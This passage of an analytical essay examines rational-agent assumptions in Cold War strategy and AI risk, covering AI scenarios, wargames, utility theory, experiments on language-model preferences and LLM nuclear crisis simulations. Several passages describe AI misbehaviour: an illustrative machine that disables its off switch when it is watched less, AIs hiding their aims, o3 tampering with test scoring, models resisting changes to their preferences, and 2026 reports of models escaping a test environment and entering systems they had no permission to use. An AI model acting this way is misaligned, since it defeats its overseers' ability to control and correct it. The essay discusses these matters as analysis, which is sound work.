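In July 2026 the same group published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries continue to build more capable systems, but slowly, and can check that the others are doing the same.

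It would not feel slow. According to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. In the group's economic model, the world economy grows about 200-fold during that decade, or roughly 70 per cent a year.

Kahn had listed trying out policies as one purpose of a scenario, and *AI 2040* is closer to that than to a forecast. Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Lawfare discussed the method with Kokotajlo as "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by describing in detail how it would work. A proposal that two countries agree to slow down can omit who inspects the computers and what happens when one side suspects the other of cheating, but a scenario writer has to decide both.

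One of the first comments on the announcement already shows the value of the exercise. The reader admired the detail but noticed that the story seemed to assume politicians would accept the AI safety community's view by 2028. It also left out the obvious possibility that the American government might take over the AI companies. If voters became frightened of AI, a candidate who promised a takeover could easily beat one who promised inspections. There may be a good answer to these objections, but a short policy paper would have given the reader much less to object to.

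### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build AI powerful enough to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It began as a free-form exercise and gained fuller rules in 2019, so its designers tried both approaches that had divided RAND. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. They trace scenario analysis to Kahn and say they studied traditional war games when they designed theirs, so the borrowing is documented.

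Usually 8 to 12 people play in four teams. Two teams are governments, such as the United States and China, and two are technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research effort. It can keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

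Several patterns recurred:

- Governments and companies spied on one another in most games, often to steal AI models.
- Companies talked to governments about safety but often neglected it in their own research.
- Teams tended to form an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the side that was losing sometimes attacked to stop the other from using its AI.
- Players often left negotiations until the end, and agreements made in a hurry tended to collapse.
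- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI in the last turn.

The last pattern is more dangerous than it sounds, because each team rolls separately and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If two teams each have a 70 per cent chance of a safe result, the chance that both are safe is only 49 per cent.

Nearly all the good endings involved cooperation. They were most likely when teams recognised the danger early, spent years building trust and agreed on strict checks. After four years, the three facilitators were much more worried that an AI race could lead to war.

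Some of these results follow from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments usually reacted too slowly to keep up with the companies, but they also explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. That assumption may be realistic, but playing the game 43 times adds no evidence for it. The collapse of late agreements is more informative because the players caused it, though it doesn't show that presidents would behave the same way.

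Most of the players already knew or cared about AI, and all five of the conference games took place at effective altruism conferences. The facilitators wrote up only 17 of the 43 games on the form meant for that purpose and otherwise relied on client reports and memory. They also helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results. Like RAND's social scientists, they make a stronger case when they recommend the game as a way to learn.

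RAND has also gone back to gaming. In 2025 it ran an exercise called *Infinite Potential*, in which the crisis was a robot insurgency. No government has experienced one, so a game may be the only way for officials to discover what they would not know how to do. How often players lose to the robots would not measure the danger, just as the mathematicians' hydrogen bombs did not measure it in 1954.

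### Persuasion and hidden assumptions

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates. AI researchers in Grace's poll also gave higher estimates when the question specified loss of control as the route to extinction. *AI 2027* has far more detail than either question, including OpenBrain's revenue for 2026 ($35 billion) and its electricity use. It includes these figures so that people can check them, which is admirable, but a reader who doesn't check them may just find the story more believable.

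A scenario can also change the behaviour it describes. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. The story warns against racing, but a reader who believes its first half, in which superintelligence is close and China is just behind, could decide that America should go faster. *AI 2027* says it recommends neither of its endings, and *AI 2040* argues for a deal with China, so it would be unfair to accuse their authors of wanting a race. It is harder to tell whether they have encouraged one. Reports from war games are mildly reassuring, since RAND's players grew more cautious and the Intelligence Rising facilitators grew more worried about races. But scenarios may not affect readers the same way, because readers don't have to live with the results of a reckless move as players do for the rest of a game.

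One partial remedy is to publish several stories. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five, each with two endings. They differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. A reader who sees ten outcomes is less likely to mistake one of them for a forecast. But each story gets less attention, and it is harder to say afterwards that the writers were wrong.

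Kokotajlo's group defends the single detailed story by saying that writing it out made them notice questions they had missed, and it offered prizes for rival scenarios. This is the best argument for the method, and the comment about a government takeover shows that it can work. It works less well for assumptions that the writers share with most of their readers. RAND's mathematicians wrote down exactly how much of a country a hydrogen bomb would destroy, and anyone at the table could have questioned the figures, but the objections came mainly from the social scientists, who had not helped to build the game.

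## Does it mislead to treat an advanced AI as a single rational agent?

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* depends on AI systems that hold to their own aims and hide them from the people who run them. Many people who worry about AI risk imagine an advanced AI this way, as one mind with consistent goals that chooses the best means to reach them. RAND's analysts often imagined the Soviet Union similarly. A theorem that von Neumann helped to prove in the 1940s does not support this picture of AI, though some writers have used it as a defense. A better argument is that companies train AI systems to get results, and customers pay for the ones that do. Experiments on language models give mixed evidence. More capable models answer short questions about their preferences more consistently, but the longer a model works on a task, the more its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

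### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Game theory needs a number for how much each player values each outcome. In the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947), von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get these numbers from choices alone, including choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, gives the example of a traveller who ranks London, Singapore and Cairo. She may also choose between a guaranteed trip to Singapore and a ticket with a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo.

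The theorem starts from four axioms about her preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers London to Singapore and Singapore to Cairo, she prefers London to Cairo.
- Continuity: if Singapore comes between the other two, some lottery between London and Cairo is exactly as good to her as Singapore.
- Independence: if she prefers London to Cairo, she also prefers a coin toss between London and staying at home to a coin toss between Cairo and staying at home. The part that two gambles share makes no difference.

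Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys all four axioms chooses as if they had assigned every outcome a numerical utility and always picked the option with the highest expected utility. For example, if London is assigned a utility of 1 and Cairo 0, and the traveller thinks Singapore is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of London and a 40 per cent chance of Cairo, then Singapore's utility is 0.6. The ticket in Amadae's example has an expected utility of only 0.2, so the traveller takes the certain trip.

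The words "as if" matter because the traveller does not have to calculate anything. The theorem also leaves open what she values and whether anybody obeys the axioms. People often break rules of this kind, for example by avoiding bets with unknown odds in the Ellsberg paradox.

The axioms do not refer to minds. Amadae argues that Cold War rationality left out understanding so that the same theory could cover people, companies, computers and nuclear powers. She regards this as a loss, because something that only follows rules need not grasp what a nuclear war would mean. The omission also made the theory easy to apply to AI decades later. The writers who applied it took the theorem from economics, where it was standard, so their work and RAND's have a common source.

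### The money pump

The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that breaking them wastes money. Suppose another traveller has circular preferences. He prefers London to Singapore, Singapore to Cairo, and Cairo to London, and he will pay $10 to exchange a ticket for one he prefers. He starts with $300 and a ticket to London.

1. He exchanges London for Cairo and has $290.
2. He exchanges Cairo for Singapore and has $280.
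3. He exchanges Singapore for London and has $270.

He has his original ticket back but is $30 poorer. After ten rounds he has no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version in 1955. McKinsey had worked on game theory at RAND before then.

A traveller can avoid the money pump by foreseeing the third exchange and refusing the first, and he loses nothing if nobody offers him the exchanges. Still, the example shows why circular preferences are a poor guide for anyone pursuing a goal.

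### From consistent choices to a machine that resists its off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines that can improve themselves. He argued that such a machine would remove inconsistent preferences, because they waste its resources, until it acted as a maximiser of expected utility. It would then protect itself, guard its goals against change and acquire resources, even if its designers had only wanted it to play chess. Yudkowsky added that a very capable agent would at least look consistent to people, since it would already have found any waste they could see.

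Bostrom turned the second half of the argument into a general claim, now known as instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because staying in operation and having more resources help achieve almost any goal.

For example, a hypothetical machine aims only to write as many reports as possible. It will write 100 reports if it stays on, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts.

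- If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.8 × 100 = 80 reports.
- If it disables the switch, which takes the time of five reports, it expects 95.

A maximiser disables the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the operators will catch it and shut it down, disabling the switch yields an average of only 0.7 × 95 = 66.5 reports. That is fewer than it would produce by leaving the switch alone, so it does. The same machine can therefore become dangerous when people watch it less closely.

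This calculation requires only a machine that plans and has a goal in the future, not the theorem. Critics have concentrated on the separate question of whether advanced AI systems will be like that.

### Three objections

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to the complete history in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. This robot has no use for money or power. The traveller who went round in circles is also a maximiser if he enjoys exchanging tickets. Predicting that an AI will seek resources requires assuming that its utility depends on some result in the world, such as the number of reports, and the theorem doesn't provide that assumption. The objection defeats the claim that the danger of a capable AI follows from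 mathematics alone, but Shah did not conclude that AI is safe, because people may build machines with such goals for other reasons.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the axiom of completeness in 2023. Some people have no preference between a ticket to London and a ticket to Cairo, and still have none when $10 is added to the London ticket. If they were indifferent, the $10 would decide the matter, so their preferences are incomplete. They can still avoid being exploited by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they trade the London ticket plus $10 for the Cairo ticket, they then refuse to trade the Cairo ticket for the London ticket alone. They lose nothing, even though they don't maximise expected utility.

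John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, replied that an agent with gaps in its preferences resembles a committee in which each member has a veto. They argued that the members could all expect to do better by making a deal in advance, and that the committee would then act more like a single maximiser. They may be right, but this is a prediction about which deals an AI would make, and an agent can escape the money pump by following Thornley's rule without making any deals. Thornley also thinks these gaps could be useful, because an AI with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would have no reason to give anything up to disable its off switch.

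Eric Drexler, an engineer at Bostrom's institute, questioned whether there would be a single agent at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that very advanced abilities could come from many services, each with a limited task and budget. One might design a chip and another check the design, while others improved the services themselves. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any of them planning a decade ahead. Each would be closer to Herbert Simon's boundedly rational decision-maker, who settles for something good enough, than to the theorem's perfect maximiser.

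### Why companies might build agents anyway

The best reply to Drexler is the writer Gwern Branwen's 2016 argument that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only give advice, because they don't have to wait for a person and can learn faster by choosing what to try next. Events have mostly supported this. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long programming tasks on their own. Drexler's argument still has some force, since a company can give each agent a narrow job that ends when the work is done.

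Training may also favour systems that pursue goals. In reinforcement learning over many varied tasks, a system that keeps pursuing a result when circumstances change will earn more reward than one that has memorised a routine. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) doubt that this will produce reliable maximisers. They point out that only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible systems that change over time act as optimisers of one fixed goal, so an AI is unlikely to become one without considerable effort.

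This argument from rarity is weaker than it sounds. Only a tiny fraction of possible systems can translate French, yet companies have trained many that can. Companies also work hard to make AI systems pursue goals over long tasks. How well that work is succeeding matters more, and researchers have begun to measure it.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

The most direct test of the axioms comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote the plan for deterrence by sabotage. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. Here,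 "prefers" means only that a model chooses one outcome more often than the other.

Because the answers varied, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The chance that a model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ uses the normal curve to convert the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A model's preferences are close to consistent if one set of numbers predicts nearly all of its choices.

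This worked better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes formed a circle like the traveller's three cities, whereas random choices would produce circles a quarter of the time. When the options were lotteries, the more capable models also came closer to the expected-utility formula, even if they had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with the results of an election.

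Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but a true maximiser would name that option every time.

The results for instrumental goals were mixed. More capable models were less willing to accept a future in which their preferences had changed, as Omohundro would have expected. But they were also more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI power by force, and they did not favor other kinds of power any more than less capable models did. The models were only answering questions, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the answers do not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

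The most widely repeated result was that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result arose because GPT-4o had been forced to choose. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales, one with no middle option and one that included "no preference". GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the first scale but chose "no preference" in every comparison on the second.

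Khan and colleagues also found instability in five leading models. Reversing the order of the answers to survey questions often shifted a model's opinions by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In a mock hiring task, asking the models to explain their reasoning before rating two cover letters changed which letter they favoured.

These results undermine the figure of ten lives for one, but they weaken the rest of *Utility Engineering* less. A model that always answers "no preference" can still be consistent, since the axioms allow indifference. It may also have learned to give the respectable answer, as a person with a slight prejudice might. And a changing scale can't easily explain why circular preferences became so rare. However, the forced choice hides how strong a preference is. A model that leans very slightly towards one country will still produce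 a clear ranking after enough questions, and may never act on that preference.

### Mistakes that vary and mistakes that repeat

A one-letter answer takes no planning, and the argument about dangerous AI concerns systems that carry out long plans. Hägele and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or hold its research fellowships, looked at what happens when models make mistakes on longer tasks. They split a model's error into two parts:

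error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10, 16, 10, 16 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

The last column shows what they call incoherence. A machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal should resemble the first row, while a "hot mess", their name for a system whose failures serve no goal, should resemble the second.

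The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open-weight Qwen3 family to answer questions about science and AI safety and to repair software, usually at least 30 times for each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Long attempts were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate, so the pattern did not arise only because hard questions take longer.

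Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as incoherent as the small models or more so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their grasp of the goal improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

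Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like a machine carrying out a plan. But their measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and the total error shrinks as models improve. If a model's error falls from 10 to 1 while the share from variance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the variance still falls from 5 to 0.8. The model is then more incoherent by this measure but much more dependable.

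The researchers acknowledge a more serious limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, so there was little reward misspecification, and they worry that in real training a badly chosen reward would produce consistent errors that eventually outweigh the random ones. OpenAI's o3 was not making a random error when it tampered with the scoring of its tests. A model with a hidden aim might also answer science questions well, so a test like this would not reveal the aim.

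The two experiments' results are compatible, because a model can give consistent answers about what it prefers and still be unreliable at achieving it, as many people are. Both experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put language models in the role that Cold War strategists gave to a rational government. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, on a ladder that Payne adapted from one of Herman Kahn's.

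At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, however badly it was losing. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but it went further once nuclear weapons were involved.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every time to the other models. It often wrote that opponents were exploiting its restraint, but it stayed restrained. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent of its matches against the others. Payne warns that a model that seems safe in one setting may not be safe in another.

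The change could be rational. Alchian and Williams also turned on each other at the end of their 100 rounds at RAND, when neither could retaliate. But the games with deadlines also tended to have more desperate stories, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

The stories were extreme. In one, both players were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". In another, defeat would mean the imprisonment or execution of their leaders. In the podcast episode *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, the historian Campo calls this baiting the AI and notes that Kennedy faced nothing so dire in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

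Payne's defence is that the same stories produced very different behaviour in different models, so the wording can't have determined the results. But the wording could still have pushed all the models in the same direction, despite the differences between them.

The game's rules also rewarded escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more violent action than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. Threatening to destroy cities gained much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. RAND's mathematicians had also written rules that rewarded striking first, and their players had dropped the bomb.

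A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises another rule. Once a side had raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more violent. Accidents never made an action milder. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two by accident and one because Gemini chose it.

The 95 per cent figure also makes the players seem more aggressive than they were, because it counts games rather than decisions. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include at least one.

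In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report different results from a game of their own. AI players led two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. This suggests that the objective matters more than the model's character. But the analysts ran each version only a few times, and their players could also write any move instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the two explanations.

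If they are right, the result is reassuring about how models act without orders but alarming about how they act when following orders. Wiener's war machine caused a disaster by pursuing victory as people had defined it.

League and Dawson also ran games set in the Napoleonic Wars, in which the AI players had France invade Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation. A rational agent would have considered the situation first. The AI players seem to have been repeating history, and some of the nuclear threats in Payne's games may likewise have been repeated from Cold War books.

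### How to make AI safe when nobody knows how it will fail

If advanced AI systems fail coherently, ordinary testing is not enough. A machine like the report writer leaves its switch alone when it is likely to be caught, so good behaviour in a test may show only that it recognised the test. Developers would need to get the goal right during training, look for hidden aims inside the model, and limit what it can do until they trust it. Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's preferences directly, and tried shifting one model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Hägele and colleagues expect incoherent failures, but they also want more work on badly specified goals, because a bad goal is the main thing that could make the failures consistent.

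Incoherent failures call for the methods that engineers use against accidents. Suppose three copies of a model each make a certain mistake 10 per cent of the time, independently. A majority vote among them is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's answers similarly reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged. If all three copies share the same wrong goal, voting won't correct it. The vote also has to happen before the model acts, because some actions, such as deleting a database, may be impossible to undo.

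Failures may also come from interactions between AI systems, and testing each system alone would miss them. In one of Payne's scenarios, each side's allies were watching for weakness, and the outcome depended heavily on which players took part.

| Players | Most extreme action | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threatening to destroy major cities | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland | 19 |
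| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 |

Testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have made it look much safer than it was. Drexler's services would face this problem as well, because limited programs that each work properly can together produce a result that none of them was designed to produce. Developers would have to test AI systems in groups, record the messages the systems exchange, and make sure that people can stop the whole group.

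Testing rival AI systems against one another is hardest for armed forces. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that no leader will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne does not expect it either. But armies already use AI to find targets and plan strikes. Singer expects opposing systems to meet for the first time in a real crisis, because no country will reveal what its systems can do. Payne, by contrast, could test three companies' models against one another because all three were on sale.

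## Does it mislead to treat governments and AI companies as single rational actors?

In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, one language model made every decision for a country. Real governments have ministries, armed services and rival officials, and AI companies have departments and factions, but strategists often write about "the Soviet Union", "China" or "OpenAI" as if each were a single rational actor. This simplification works fairly well for identifying the pressures on a government or company, but badly for predicting exactly what either will do and when. Plans to deter or pause an AI project depend on those details.

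### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality for the idea that people pursue their goals sensibly, but with limited information, time and ability to calculate, so they stop searching once they find something good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, can't wait to see every possible offer. Most sellers decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer above it. They lower that price if no offer comes for months, and raise it if three come on the first day.

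Such a seller can get different results from the same two buyers. Suppose the acceptable price is £300,000, and one buyer will offer £310,000 and the other £340,000. The seller takes whichever offer comes first, while a perfect maximiser who knew about both would always get £340,000. To predict the sale, an outsider has to know how the offers reach the seller as well as what the seller wants.

Simon drafted his best-known paper on the limits of human rationality as a RAND consultant in the early 1950s. He thought organisations help people cope with these limits by splitting a problem among departments and giving each one rules to follow. Each department then sees only its own part, which is also how Hitch's sub-optimisation begins.

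### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers considered doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a naval blockade. They chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explained this choice three times, using a different model of government each time. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who consulted for RAND, thanked Schelling and Andrew Marshall for their criticism when he published a shorter version. He compared foreign policy to a chess game that people can watch only on a screen. They assume that one player is moving the pieces, but each group of pieces might be following its own routine, or several players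 might be bargaining over every move.

If the government was a single rational actor, it chose the blockade because the alternatives were worse. Doing nothing would have looked weak, and an invasion would have set American troops against Soviet ones. An air strike would have killed Russians and might have missed some missiles. A blockade was firm, took place where the US Navy was strongest, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

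The explanation based on organisational routines starts earlier, with how the choice reached Kennedy. An agent in Cuba saw the back of a missile on 12 September, and the report took nine days to reach Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) headquarters. On 4 October officials approved a flight over western Cuba, but the successful flight came ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should go. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force planned a much larger attack of up to 500 sorties, because its planners had classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts later worked out that moving one would take six days, but by then the blockade had begun.

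Allison's third explanation is bargaining among officials. Kennedy had publicly promised in September to act if the Soviet Union put offensive weapons in Cuba, and congressional elections were weeks away, so he could hardly do nothing. He first favoured an air strike. McNamara thought the missiles barely changed the military balance. The heads of the armed services saw a chance to get rid of Castro. The president's brother Robert did not want him to order a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. When McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen all settled on a blockade, the president's most trusted advisers were opposed to the generals. Allison thought the result would probably have been an air strike if the crisis had come in April 1961, when Robert Kennedy and Sorensen did not attend such meetings.

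These explanations can all be true, because they answer different questions. The single-actor model explains well enough why the missiles made some strong American response likely. Allison needed the other two models to explain why that response was a blockade and why it came in late October.

Allison's evidence was weaker than his argument. He relied heavily on memoirs and journalism from people close to Kennedy, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes the early accounts as portraits of a heroic president who made the Soviets back down. Those accounts left out Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Allison also argued that the Navy kept its blockade line far out at sea after Kennedy had ordered it closer to Cuba, but admitted this was "somewhat speculative".

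The three models also lead to different advice about deterrence. An analyst who assumes a single rational actor asks whether a first strike could destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. One who studies routines asks who can physically launch the missiles and what they have rehearsed. In 1914 Tsar Nicholas II could order a full mobilisation or none, because the Russian army had no workable plan for a partial one. An analyst who studies bargaining asks whether any official could solve a problem of their own by attacking. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though Admiral Yamamoto, who designed the attack, predicted victories for up to a year and had no confidence in a longer war.

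### What the Soviet side was planning

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, researchers could read some of its allies' war plans and interview its officers. In *'People, ideas, machines' II*, Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, concludes from this evidence that American nuclear strategy rested on a false theory. He draws on a book by the American strategist Keith Payne (not the Kenneth Payne of the simulated crises).

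Keith Payne mainly argues that American officials confused "rational" with "reasonable". A leader can choose effective means to a goal that outsiders find monstrous, as Hitler often did. Schelling recommended "vicarious problem solving", in which analysts imagine themselves in the other government's place, but they may bring American values with them. This mistake is separate from the one Allison attacked, because even a country with one ruler and no factions can surprise people who have misjudged what the ruler wants.

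The war plans contradicted a common American hope that both sides would escalate slowly and signal at each step. A 1964 plan that a historian found in Prague had Czechoslovak troops fighting across West Germany toward Lyon amid nuclear strikes. Later Soviet plans emphasized fighting without nuclear weapons for as long as possible more than earlier ones had. Cummings's claim that the Soviets planned to use nuclear weapons early and heavily therefore fits the 1960s better than the 1980s.

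Former Soviet officers also revealed that the Soviets had more than 40,000 troops in Cuba, about twice the figure Allison used, and roughly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. American planners had not known about those warheads, which the Soviets might have used against an invasion force as it landed. American intelligence also never found where the Soviets stored the warheads for the larger missiles. So the Air Force's doubts about a surgical strike were more sensible than Allison believed, even if its planners had the wrong reasons.

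In 1995 John Hines and two colleagues published interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons designers in a study for the Pentagon office that Marshall then ran. They reported that the ministries in charge of arms factories had pushed through more weapons than the armed forces wanted. The size of the Soviet arsenal was thus partly due to the factories' political influence, though American analysts had often looked for a strategic purpose behind it.

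But the interviews also supported the most important American assumption, that Soviet leaders understood what a nuclear war would do to their country and badly wanted to avoid one. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told his colleagues on 25 October that he was prepared to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. He was weighing consequences, much as Schelling would have expected.

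Analysts who treated the Soviet government as a single actor seem to have been right that Moscow did not want a nuclear war and wrong about how its forces might have fought one. This judgment is tentative, because retired officers have reasons to present themselves as prudent, and a war plan records what generals prepared, not what a leader would have ordered. The single-actor approach also explained little about accidents. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, and the outcome depended on a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who judged it a false alarm.

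### Are "the US" and "China" racing?

Most models of an AI race between countries have two players who each decide whether to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the case for racing assumes the other side is racing or soon will be, and they doubt that assumption.

American policy since 2025 is hard to describe as one choice. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. That April it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would allow the sales again. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had spent two months restricting American companies' own advanced models. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for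 reporting AI incidents.

One could still explain all this as a single strategy, but an analyst who is determined to find one nearly always can. The restrictions limited who could use the models, not how fast companies could build better ones, so a government that wanted to keep its lead might well have imposed them. It might also have sold chips to keep China dependent on American suppliers. In 1967 *The New York Times* wondered why the Soviet Union was building missile defences while relations with the West improved. Allison's answer was that the Soviet air-defence force had its own budget and was carrying on with its job. American export officials, diplomats and security agencies also have separate jobs, and nobody has yet published the records that would show how far they were following one plan.

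Chinese policy has had similar contradictions. After Washington agreed to let H20 sales to China resume, Chinese regulators discouraged technology companies from buying the chip, although those companies needed chips. This could have been a deliberate sacrifice to build up Chinese chipmakers, or regulators and companies may have wanted different things. Outsiders know much less about arguments in Beijing than about those in Washington, so they can easily overestimate how united China is.

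The hotline makes sense on Allison's account. He suggested that an American president and a Soviet leader might understand each other's problem better than their own subordinates did, because both lived with responsibility for a nuclear war. But a hotline's usefulness depends on the reports that reach the people using it. In Cuba, a sighting by the government's own agent took nine days to reach headquarters. The first people to notice an AI system out of control would probably work for a company. They would have to tell their managers, and the managers would have to tell the government, before anyone could warn the other country.

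### Inside the companies

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety, but real companies sometimes end up with a level that nobody chose. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models also got into systems they had no permission to use. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's models could do this because they accidentally had internet access during tests.

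OpenAI brought in METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had put its near-term interests ahead of safety.

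OpenAI and Balesni both described a company acting for one reason, though they disagreed about which. Someone who studies routines would notice that OpenAI had asked outsiders to investigate but also had strict rules about what staff could tell outsiders, so an employee might break a rule by doing the job well. Someone who studies bargaining would ask whether the three had lost an internal argument about openness. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

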